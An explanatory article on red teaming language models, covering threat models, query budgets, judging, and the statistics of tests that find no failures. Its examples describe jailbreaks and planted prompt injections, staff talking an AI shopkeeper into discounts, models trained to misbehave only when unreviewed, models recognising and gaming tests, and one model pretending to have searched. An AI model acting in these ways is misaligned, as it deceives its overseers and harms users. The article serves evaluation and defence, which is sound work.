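# Red teaming of language models: query budgets, coverage of failure modes, and black-box versus white-box attacks

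## What red teaming a language model involves

Red teaming a language model means attacking it, in the interest of its owner or the public, to find out how it fails before someone else does. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text. Chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service bots run on language models. The target of the attack may be the model alone or the whole product, including its instructions, filters and tools. The attacker may be a person, a script or a second model.

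*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the term "red teaming" to simulations that the US military ran in the 1960s to anticipate Soviet threats, and computer security uses it for realistic attacks that test a system's defences. Definitions for AI vary in how adversarial the testing must be. The *Issue Brief* on evaluations before release from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, quotes a White House order of October 2023, which describes "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". The brief adds that red teamers usually simulate a particular adversary. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines the term more loosely, so that any structured exploration of a new system's risks would count.

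### Two studies from 2022

Earlier testers mostly relied on people to write the attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model attack another. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was also Gopher, with a one-line prompt that led it to generate half a million questions one might ask somebody. A smaller model, which the team had trained to recognise offensive language, flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, or 3.7%. The same questions also drew out 1,709 replies that repeated at least 13 consecutive words of training text. When the team changed the prompt so that the attacker asked for phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained one, and a few were real people's mobile numbers.

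Later that year, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) described manual red teaming on a large scale. The team, at the AI developer Anthropic, hired 324 US crowdworkers to try to make a chatbot behave badly. The workers carried out 38,961 attacks, each a conversation usually of one to four turns. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful, so each turn gave two chances to catch a harmful one. The chatbot ran on models of three sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, with four levels of safety treatment, and the workers did not know which model they were talking to. They rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. About 50 of the workers produced some 80% of the attacks.

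### How it differs from a benchmark

Red teamers write new inputs and change them according to how the target responds, whereas a benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Anyone can rerun a benchmark, so it suits comparisons between models or versions of one model. Red teaming results are less comparable because two teams of different skill will get different results from the same model.

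Red teaming offers a chance of finding failures that nobody wrote down beforehand. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can pass a fixed benchmark and still fail when the same request is framed slightly differently or spread over several turns. Ganguli's team found an example. One of their safety treatments was a prompt containing 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. It had reduced toxic output on a fixed set of test prompts, but it made no discernible difference against live attackers. The team suggested that the fixed prompts had been less adversarial than people in conversation.

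Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found a much wider gap in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested two defences meant to stop a model from obeying instructions planted in the documents it reads. One marks the trusted text with special symbols, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A benchmark's ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. An adaptive attack, which the attacker changes in response to the defence, succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

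Benchmarks can still be useful to a red team. OpenAI turns the findings of its red teaming exercises into automated tests that it can repeat on later models, though these tests become less useful as attackers change their methods.

### Stating the threat and choosing goals

Suppose an online bookshop uses a bot to answer customers' questions. The shop has put a staff discount code in the bot's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any customer writes. These instructions tell the bot not to reveal the code. The owner wants to know whether the bot could still reveal it.

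Red teaming begins with a statement of who might attack, what they control and what they want. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends turning a usage rule into a requirement that a test can show is not met. For example, "Customers may not have the staff code" becomes "the safeguards must prevent customers from obtaining the staff code through the chat". The institute also advises developers to state which attackers they have in mind and what they assume about them.

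The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes attackers who can send queries to a model from those who can alter material the model will read, tamper with its training data or modify the model itself. The first two kinds matter for the bookshop. A customer can send the bot messages, and anyone who can post a book review controls some of what the bot reads if it consults reviews when it answers.

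That difference separates the two best-known kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for a weapon. A prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, that make the model act against its user's interests. A review that tells the bot to send shoppers to a fake checkout page would be a prompt injection, with another customer as the victim. The customer who coaxes out the code is closer to a jailbreaker, although the shop, rather than the model's developer, set the rule being broken.

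NIST calls prompt injection "direct" when the user's own messages override the operator's instructions, and "indirect" when a third party plants the overriding instructions. A narrower sense of the term, which Nasr and colleagues also use, covers only the third-party case. It is more practical for a tester because it separates attacks by the user from attacks on the user, which call for different defences.

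Next come the goals. A goal is one specific bad outcome, precise enough that someone can look at a reply and decide whether it happened. "Make the bot misbehave" will not do. For the bookshop, four would be a reasonable start:

- the bot states the code;
- the bot confirms a code that the customer has guessed;
- the bot grants the discount to a customer who has no code;
- the bot, after reading a planted review, sends another shopper to a fake checkout page.

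A list like this directs effort but also limits what testers look for. Ganguli's team instead left the instructions fairly open to encourage creativity. The resulting attacks were varied but missed some kinds of failure. Nobody tried to get the models to produce harmful computer code, although the models' training data included code. The team's own staff found in informal testing that asking a model to play a malevolent character worked well, but the released data had no attacks of that type. The team concluded that combining a prepared list with free exploration might be worthwhile.

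Microsoft did roughly that with GPT-4, according to a separate Frontier Model Forum *Issue Brief* on red teaming. More than 20 Microsoft experts first explored the raw model without a fixed list. More than 50 then attacked the Bing chatbot built on it, in weekly rounds with set priorities, and still found new risks.

### Fixing the access and the budget

How much an attacker can see of the target decides which methods are open to them. Nasr and colleagues use three levels:

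- **White-box.** The attacker has the model's weights (its parameters), can observe its internal states while it runs, and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would shift the output.
- **Black-box with output scores.** The attacker can only send inputs, but each answer comes with numbers showing how likely the model found each possible token, a token being a word or piece of a word.
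- **Black-box with text only.** The attacker sends inputs and reads the replies.

The bookshop's testers need not limit themselves to text just because its customers have nothing else. If the shop runs a model whose weights are public, an attacker can download and study it. NIST notes that even when the weights are secret, attackers can build an attack on an open model and transfer it to a closed one. Knowing the defences is separate from having access to the model, and Nasr's team advises companies to give human testers the details of any defence in place.

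Testers also have to choose which version of the model to attack. OpenAI observes that testing an early model without safeguards shows what new risks its abilities bring, but would not necessarily expose gaps in the safeguards planned for release. The choice is easy for the bookshop owner, who cares about the finished bot, including its instructions and any filters around it.

A query is one input sent to the target, together with the response. The query budget is the number of queries an attacker may use on a goal or on a whole test. Wei and colleagues include the budget in their definition of the task by limiting the set of attack prompts to N members.

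In practice, several things limit how many queries a red team can send. Providers charge for using their models, and many limit how fast a customer can send requests. NIST's list of possible defences includes capping the total number of queries, banning users who appear malicious and checking identities. An outsider who attacks a live service may therefore be banned long before running out of money. A developer can lift such limits for its own testers. Anthropic did so for the biosecurity specialists who probed its models in 2023, and gave them an interface without the monitoring used on its public products.

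Red teaming with specialists is limited by their time. Anthropic's exercise took more than 150 hours with them over six months. Crowdworkers are cheaper. Most of the crowdworkers in Ganguli's study earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, which works out to under two dollars an attack and roughly $60,000 to $75,000 for the whole collection. A model that writes attacks costs even less per query, so testing may continue until the release date.

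Specialists disagree about how large the attacker's budget should be. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power, because they consider a defence insecure if a day's work on a cluster of graphics processors can break it. For tests of a model's most dangerous abilities, the Frontier Model Forum prefers to assume a specific attacker with specific means rather than one with unlimited resources. The choice depends largely on what the test is meant to find out. Nasr's assumption is right for learning whether a defence can be broken at all. A shop that wants to know whether bored customers will extract a discount code from its chatbot can reasonably limit the budget to the effort such customers would make, as long as it doesn't then claim that the chatbot is unbreakable.

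Suppose the owner allows 50 queries for each goal, 200 in all.

### Attacking and judging

Attacks can come from people, a list of known tricks, a model that writes and revises them, or a mathematical search that uses the target's gradients. A person attacking the bookshop bot would probably ask for the code outright and, when refused, make up a story about being a new employee who lost an email and has a manager waiting.

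In 2025, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs let a version of Anthropic's Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office, with the staff as customers. The staff immediately tried to make it misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for dangerous instructions, but people talked it into providing numerous discount codes over the company chat, and it gave away some goods, including a tungsten cube. The model would have passed a test limited to dangerous topics, because it failed only on the commercial requests.

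Someone or something must then decide which responses count as failures. This judge may be a person, a rule or another model. A rule seems enough for the bookshop, since a program can search every reply for the code. Say it finds 11 replies that contain it. A person who reads the transcripts finds two more failures, one where the bot wrote the code with spaces between the letters, and one where it answered yes to a correct guess. The full results might look like this:

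| Goal | Attempts | Successes (rule) | Successes (person) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State the code | 50 | 11 | 12 |
| Confirm a guessed code | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Grant the discount without a code | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Send a shopper to a fake checkout | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The usual summary is the attack success rate (ASR), which can be calculated from the table in two ways. As a share of attempts, it is 13 out of 200, or 6.5%. As a share of goals achieved at least once in 50 attempts, written ASR@50, it is two out of four, or 50%. Both are correct, but a report that gives "the ASR" without specifying which is of little use to readers. The result also depends on the judge, and by the rule's count ASR@50 would have been 25%. The zeros in two of the table's rows do not show that the true success rate for those goals is zero.

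Judging gets harder when the failure is a matter of opinion. Ganguli's team had three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations and rate how far each attack had succeeded. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Kappa between the original attacker and the reviewers was 0.32 on a five-point scale. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's rating brought it to 0.55 at best. Some attacks called for knowledge of chemistry or weapons that the workers may not have had. OpenAI expects this problem to grow, since more capable models give answers that fewer people are qualified to assess.

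Models that act as judges are faster than human judges, but they also make mistakes. Perez and colleagues warned that a flawed classifier may miss an entire kind of failure. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks can cause errors in the judge as well as the target, so they checked by hand the attacks that were judged successful.

One group of targets in Ganguli's results was trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. According to a scoring model, these targets became harder to attack as they grew larger, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. Training had rewarded the targets for good scores from that same scoring model, so good scores were to be expected. The workers' ratings are noisier, but they are more independent evidence.

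### From findings to failure modes

Many of the thirteen successful attacks on the bookshop bot may share a cause. Suppose that in all 11 cases the rule caught, the customer had claimed to work for the shop. Those 11 show one failure mode, which is that the bot believes claims it cannot check. The other two show a second, because in both the bot withheld the exact string but gave away the information. The owner then has two problems to fix, and a shorter test might have missed the rarer one.

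Perez and colleagues did this grouping by machine, sorting the roughly 18,000 questions that had drawn offensive replies into 100 clusters of similar wording. One cluster consisted of questions about what the chatbot would do if it were free of rules or consequences, and it showed that the chatbot tended to go along with a dubious premise. Their work also shows the danger of judging a test by its success rate. When they trained the attacking model to maximise offensive replies, it succeeded more than 40% of the time, but it kept exploiting the same weakness, and 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible".

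People can group red-teaming results by hand, using a list of categories. Ganguli's reviewers had 20 topic tags and picked "Other" often enough that the team doubted any fixed list would be complete.

### Repair and retest

Once testers know the failure modes, developers can choose a remedy for each. Google DeepMind (2022) listed four that followed from the Perez study: block phrases that recur in harmful replies, remove the offending text from the training data, add an example of good behaviour to the prompt, or train the model to make the harmful reply less likely. The second remedy could apply to one offensive joke the chatbot told, which occurred 546 times in its training text.

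Ganguli's team used the workers' choices between pairs of replies during the attacks to train a model that scores harmlessness. They then had the chatbot draft 16 replies each time and show only the two that scored best. This system was the hardest to attack at every model size. The team believed this was partly because it gave evasive replies, which would reduce sales if a shop used it to serve customers.

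The bookshop owner has a better option than any of these, which is to take the code out of the system prompt and let the checkout page verify who is on the staff, so that the bot has no code to reveal. This follows the approach NIST describes of designing a system on the assumption that a model with access to sensitive data may leak it. The planted review needs a separate fix because that attack does not involve the code.

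After the repair, the testers attack the model again. At a minimum they repeat the old attacks, but this shows only that those attacks no longer work, so people who know what has changed also have to try new ones. The AI Security Institute advises developers to keep reassessing after release, because new jailbreaks keep appearing.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes such a second round for the office shop. The company moved the shopkeeper to newer models, improved its tools and instructions, and put a second AI agent over it as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so some of the giving had only shifted from one form to another. The staff had also grown tired of haggling, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the repairs. They had moved on to other tricks. One employee got both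 agents to agree to a contract for onions at a price fixed months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids, and another persuaded the shopkeeper that a colleague had been elected chief executive. When attacks from inside the company slackened, Anthropic handed the shop to *Wall Street Journal* reporters, who found more ways to get things for free.

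## What a test that finds no failures proves

Two of the bookshop's four attack goals had no successes in 50 attempts. How strongly this suggests that the bot resists those attacks depends on how often a bot that occasionally fails would pass the same test.

### The rule of three

If the bot fails each query with probability p, independently of the others, it passes n queries in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A bot that fails one time in 20 would pass all 50 attempts with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%.

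The same formula gives an upper limit on p. Setting (1 − p)^n to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 50 attempts with no failures, the limit is 6% (5.8% without the approximation), so the owner can't confidently rule out that the bot falls for about one planted review in 17.

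Doctors faced this problem earlier. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded fellow surgeons of the rule when some were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. They recommended using it for series of more than 30 patients.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to language models. One of her examples is AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses all 520, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts would still have a 59.4% chance of refusing all 520, a result Kaur calls false certification.

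The 95% bound is the failure rate at which a test would find no failures only 5% of the time. It is a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the bound in later decisions to be cautious may backfire, and recommends stating what one believed before the test and updating that belief.

### How far a clean result should move the odds

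Kaur's main argument does this with odds. She supposes that a model is either a worse one, with failure rate p_u, or a better one, with failure rate p_s. She usually sets p_s at half of p_u, because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most often claim. The steps are:

1. State the odds, before the test, that the model is the worse one.
2. Work out the chance of a clean result from each model, (1 − p_u)^n and (1 − p_s)^n.
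3. Divide the worse model's chance by the better model's. This is the likelihood ratio.
4. Multiply the starting odds by that ratio.

A tester might start out thinking a model is equally likely to fail on 1 in 1,000 prompts or 1 in 2,000. If 520 prompts then produce no failures, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%, because a model with that rate is 0.77 times as likely to pass the test as one with the lower rate. With rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls from 50% to 7%. The same test result is therefore strong evidence about common failures but nearly worthless for rare ones.

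How small the ratio must be depends on the stakes. Kaur divides 1 by the starting odds times the cost of releasing an unsafe model relative to the cost of a needless delay. A regulator who starts at even odds and thinks an unsafe release 100 times as costly needs a ratio of 0.01. For small rates, the number of prompts required is roughly −ln(ratio) divided by the gap between p_u and p_s. Kaur's table of sample sizes follows from these formulas:

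| What a clean result should achieve | Rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halve the odds of the worse model | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each tenfold drop in the failure rate requires ten times as many prompts, so any limit on the number of prompts sets a failure rate below which a clean result can't meet the chosen standard. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the feasible maximum. With that many, a clean result can't halve the odds if the failure rate is below about 1 in 72,000. For the regulator who needs a hundredfold cut, the boundary is about 1 in 11,000. Below the boundary, Kaur argues, developers should stop asking for bigger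 benchmarks and rely on other evidence. She does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, lies below it, because nobody has good estimates of those rates.

The figure of 100,000 is an assumption, and it is low for a large developer. The Gopher attacker generated half a million questions in 2022. With 700,000 independent prompts, the boundary for halving the odds would move to about 1 in 500,000, but it moves only in proportion to the money spent. Half a million questions generated from one short instruction also don't count as independent prompts.

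Kaur also finds that, with 520 prompts and failure rates above about 1 in 750, a test with no failures is stronger evidence than a test with one. At a rate of 1 in 100, the worse model should fail about five times and the better one two or three times, so even a single failure is evidence that the tested model is the better one, though weaker evidence than no failures. A single failure counts against the model only at rates below about 1 in 375. Whatever the rate, a failure that testers can reproduce proves that the model can produce the output, while a test with no failures is almost no evidence about whether it can.

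Some methods need fewer samples to estimate a small failure rate when the prompt is fixed. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They sampled from the altered model and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model relative to the altered one. With 500 samples they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition.

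*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the rate of rare failures without altering the model. The model writes many answers at once, and the method pauses it at intervals to copy some of the partial answers that seem to be heading for a failure and drop some of the others. The copies share the original's statistical weight, which keeps the estimate unbiased. Liu and colleagues estimate that plain sampling may take about a million answers to measure a 1-in-100,000 event reliably.

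Both teams used the model's internals, which an outside tester of a closed model can't access. Both methods also measure risk only on prompts the tester already has, so they can't find a failure that depends on a request nobody has thought to make.

### Related prompts count for less

Test builders often write prompts in families, such as one template filled in with 25 different crimes. A model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the others, so the later ones add little information. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within it. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives an effective sample size, which ranges from the number of prompts when ρ is 0 down to the number of families when ρ is 1.

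Kaur's examples use a correlation of 0.1. Families of ten have a design effect of 1.9, so 520 prompts give as much information as about 274 independent ones. Families of 25 have a design effect of 3.4, which lowers that number to about 153. The rule of three then gives an upper bound near 2% instead of 0.57%. The correction is rough, and for a published bound Kaur recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

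Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much related questions increase the standard error on three benchmarks, using Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the standard error was 3.05 times as large once he allowed for questions that shared a passage. Squaring that gives a design effect of about 9.3, so the 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the standard error was 1.88 times as large, for a design effect of 3.5. On RACE-H, it was only 1.10 times as large. These benchmarks test ability, so the numbers may not carry over to harmful requests, but they show that the effect can range from trivial to very large.

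Attacks by the same person are also related. In Ganguli's study, the roughly 50 busiest workers averaged about 600 attacks each. With groups that large, even a correlation of 0.01 within each group would give a design effect of about 7.

A run with no failures makes the correction harder, because ρ can't be estimated from the results when every outcome is the same. The tester has to take ρ from earlier models that did fail, or assume a cautious value. The textbook standard error is also misleading. For 520 passes out of 520 it is zero, as if the tester knew the failure rate exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such formulas, which rely on the central limit theorem, when a test has fewer than a few hundred items.

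### Why a campaign is one trial

Before counting trials, a tester has to decide what a trial is. Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model gave a result for 328 prompts, four of which drew a response judged worse than a fixed refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were bad. Users receive responses, and the failure rate per response can't be worked out from the published numbers. (Repeated attempts at one goal have their own arithmetic, which a later section covers.)

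The difference is larger in a campaign, where each message depends on the replies to earlier ones. An expert who sends a hundred messages in a campaign has run one trial, because the messages are neither independent nor alike. To run a second trial, the testers must start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. Kaur thinks testers are most likely to misuse her method in their own favour by counting the messages separately. By her standard, the 50 attempts at each bookshop goal could be 50 trials or one, depending on whether the testers used what they learned from earlier attempts.

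### Telling unsafe models from safe ones

A single red-teaming campaign that finds no failures can be stronger evidence that a model is acceptable than thousands of fixed prompts that find none. Let q1 be the chance that a procedure finds a failure in an unsafe model, and q0 the chance that it finds one in an acceptable model. If the procedure finds none, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptable is (1 − q1)/(1 − q0). Kaur measures the strength of this evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe.

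Take a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. When it fails, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is 3.17 bits. A tester who started at even odds would now put the probability of an unsafe model at 10%. Fixed prompts with failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 yield so little each that it would take about 4,400 of them to match this. Kaur compares several such cases:

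| Test that finds nothing | q1 | q0 | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.38 |
| 100,000 fixed prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 72.19 |
| One campaign | 90% | 10% | 3.17 |
| Five campaigns | 90% | 10% | 15.85 |
| Five campaigns | 90% | 85% | 2.92 |

Kaur chose the rates to illustrate how the formula behaves and took none of them from a real test, so the table is not evidence that campaigns beat benchmarks in practice. It does show why an attack success rate alone isn't enough to judge how much evidence a clean result provides. The five campaigns in the last row succeed against unsafe models as often as those in the row above, but they also succeed against most safe models. Together, they provide less evidence than a single campaign that distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones.

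Real attacks can be almost unable to distinguish models that have a hidden bad behaviour from models that don't. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, and another left out obvious dangers. Five control models had no such hidden behaviour. The team tried ten attacks, which either wrote the start of the model's answer or had it play another character. The attacks drew out the bad behaviour from the trained models and the controls at indistinguishable rates.

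Retraining about 5% of each model's parameters on examples of the bad behaviour did separate them, because the models that already had the behaviour learned it more readily. The team has not compared this method with others in a realistic audit.

### Measuring q1 on a model known to be unsafe

If a red-teaming campaign finds no failures in a model, the model may be safe or the attackers may be weak. Testers can tell which only by running the same procedure on a model they already know to be unsafe and measuring how often it succeeds. Kaur calls this a positive control, a term from laboratory science. She notes that developers routinely build models known to be unsafe but almost never publish the success rate.

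Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) give examples of those rates in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models with planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty or opposition to AI regulation, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best extra tool. Even if the investigator never raised a false alarm on a clean model, a run that found nothing would provide only about 0.6 bits of evidence that the model was clean without the tool and 1.3 bits with it, well below Kaur's 3.17.

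The rate also depended heavily on how the model had been made unsafe. The best tool reached 86.6% on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It gave little advantage on models that had learned from sample conversations and were then trained not to confess by the stronger of two methods. A tester who measures q1 on an easy model will therefore overrate a clean result on a hard one. The control model must also actually behave badly. When Kane's team used smaller models from the same collection, they first screened them for how clearly each showed its planted behaviour, and kept seven.

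Estimating q0 is even harder because it requires a model that testers know is acceptable. When no estimate is available, Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q0, which tends to understate the evidence.

The AuditBench results also show why repeated campaigns may not be independent, even if each starts fresh. Using ordinary chat, the investigator found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. Suppose a model is equally likely to have either behaviour. The average success rate is 60%, so the formula for independent trials gives a 1% chance of five misses in a row. The true chance is almost 11%, because five misses in a row are much more likely when the behaviour is deference. Using different investigators with different methods would help more than using the same one again.

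### Prompts that differ from real use

The upper bounds above apply to the failure rate on prompts like those in the test. If failures cluster in requests that are rare in the test but common among users, a clean result gives no upper bound on how often users will encounter them.

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. She points out that the collection represents ordinary use. Prompts written to imitate attackers ought to look different from it, and nobody has published a large sample of real attacks to compare them with.

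*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's tests of four successive GPT-5 models with the replies users later received. The tests use prompts from real conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave. For extremist content, all four models had a failure rate of 0.0% on those prompts. In sampled ChatGPT conversations, the rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. These rates are far below what a test of ordinary size can detect, so the four clean results could not show whether the problem was growing.

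The team instead takes the opening of real conversations with an older model and has the new model write the next reply. Among failures whose rate changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts on the same categories. The rates it predicted were not always accurate. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, and the team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The team attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product.

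Realistic prompts don't remove the need for large samples either. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of a million. Testers also have to detect the failures that do occur. The team assumed that their automated audit would reliably catch a new kind of misbehaviour once it had appeared ten times. After allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only rates above roughly 1 in 35,000 from about 700,000 conversations. The rule of three, which assumes that a single occurrence is enough for detection, would have given about 1 in 230,000.

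### Models that recognise a test

A clean result is also weaker evidence of safety if the model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test. Suppose one unsafe model in five would detect the test and behave well throughout. The chance of a clean result from an unsafe model is then at least 20% however many prompts the tester adds, so the likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.2 and the evidence can't exceed 2.3 bits. Kaur makes this argument in general form and adds that a q1 measured on a reference model will be too high if the target changes its behaviour under test.

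Models can tell many tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Most of its judgements seemed to depend on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. It was much worse at telling replies to replayed real conversations from live ones.

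In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models a similar question. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and among the closed models, the newest in each family scored highest.

The evidence that models act differently when they suspect a test is weaker than the evidence that they can recognise one when asked. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the other episodes. Suspicion may have made the model more careful, or the most blatantly dangerous tasks may have both aroused suspicion and prompted refusals. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test, guessed that passing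 meant carrying out the operator's instruction, and went ahead with a hazardous pour. *SayDo* finds no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes.

An attack can look suspicious to a model whether or not it is a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in real use. The rates were similar except on jailbreak tests, where the model sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak. A model that refuses for that reason would probably refuse a real attacker too, so testers who screen for test awareness need to distinguish it from suspicion of an attack.

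## How success grows with the number of attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. How much this helps depends on p, the chance that a single attempt achieves the goal. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Averaging over the goals in a test gives the attack success rate at K attempts:

ASR@K = average over goals of [1 − (1 − p)^K]

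The formula assumes that attempts at a goal are independent and equally likely to work. That is reasonable for an attacker who repeats one procedure, but not for a campaign in which each message builds on the model's last reply.

### Why the average success rate isn't enough

ASR@1 is simply the average of p. It doesn't determine ASR@K, because the same average can come from very different sets of goals:

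| How p varies across goals | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every goal has p = 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.5, β = 49.5 | 1% | 8.8% | 43% | 78% | 93% |
| 1 goal in 100 has p = 1, the rest 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A tester who tries each goal once can't distinguish targets that have the same single-attempt attack success rate (ASR@1), even if their success rates grow differently with more attempts. For a given ASR@1, success grows fastest when every goal has the same per-attempt success probability, p. If a few goals account for most of the successes, extra attempts mostly succeed on goals that earlier attempts already achieved.

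Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found two defences whose ranking changed for this reason. They made 100 attempts at each of 100 goals against the open model Gemma-2-9B. One defence, which has the target model check a request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of attempts. The other, a separate classifier, stopped 95.6%. But the first defence failed on more goals, because its roughly 20 failures were spread over 12 goals while the classifier's roughly 440 were concentrated on 10.

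### Measuring ASR@K from stored attempts

If a tester has stored M attempts at a goal, k of them successful, the chance that K attempts picked at random from the M include a success is 1 − C(M − k, K)/C(M, K), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The tester can use this formula for any K up to M without estimating p.

In the bookshop test, the four goals had 12, 1, 0 and 0 successes in 50 attempts each. If those attempts were independent, an attacker with five tries would get the bot to state the code 76% of the time and to confirm a guess 10% of the time. Averaged over the four goals, ASR@5 is therefore about 22%. Applying the formula to the overall success rate of 6.5% would give 29%, because it treats all four goals as equally easy.

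The stored attempts must also differ from each other. Zhang and colleagues found that one part of their experiment sent the same prompt every time to a target running at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness from the replies, so their hundred attempts were nearly identical. They fixed this by raising the temperature, and they recommend routinely counting the distinct responses per goal. A low count isn't always an error, since a filter that blocks every attempt with the same canned refusal also produces one.

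The judge's errors also accumulate as K grows. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 100, independently each time. The measured ASR@100 will then be 63% even for a target that never fails. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 responses from open-weight models to each unchanged request. The success rate was 100% when a keyword rule judged the responses and 50% when a language model judged them.

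### How variation between goals produces a power law

The middle row of the table uses a beta distribution, whose shape between 0 and 1 depends on two parameters, α and β. When α is below 1, many goals have a p very close to zero.

The share of goals still unbroken after K attempts is the average of (1 − p)^K. The beta density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), so multiplying it by (1 − p)^K has the same effect as replacing β with β + K. The unbroken share is therefore the ratio of two beta functions, B(α, β + K)/B(α, β). As K grows, this approaches

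unbroken share ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × K^(−α)

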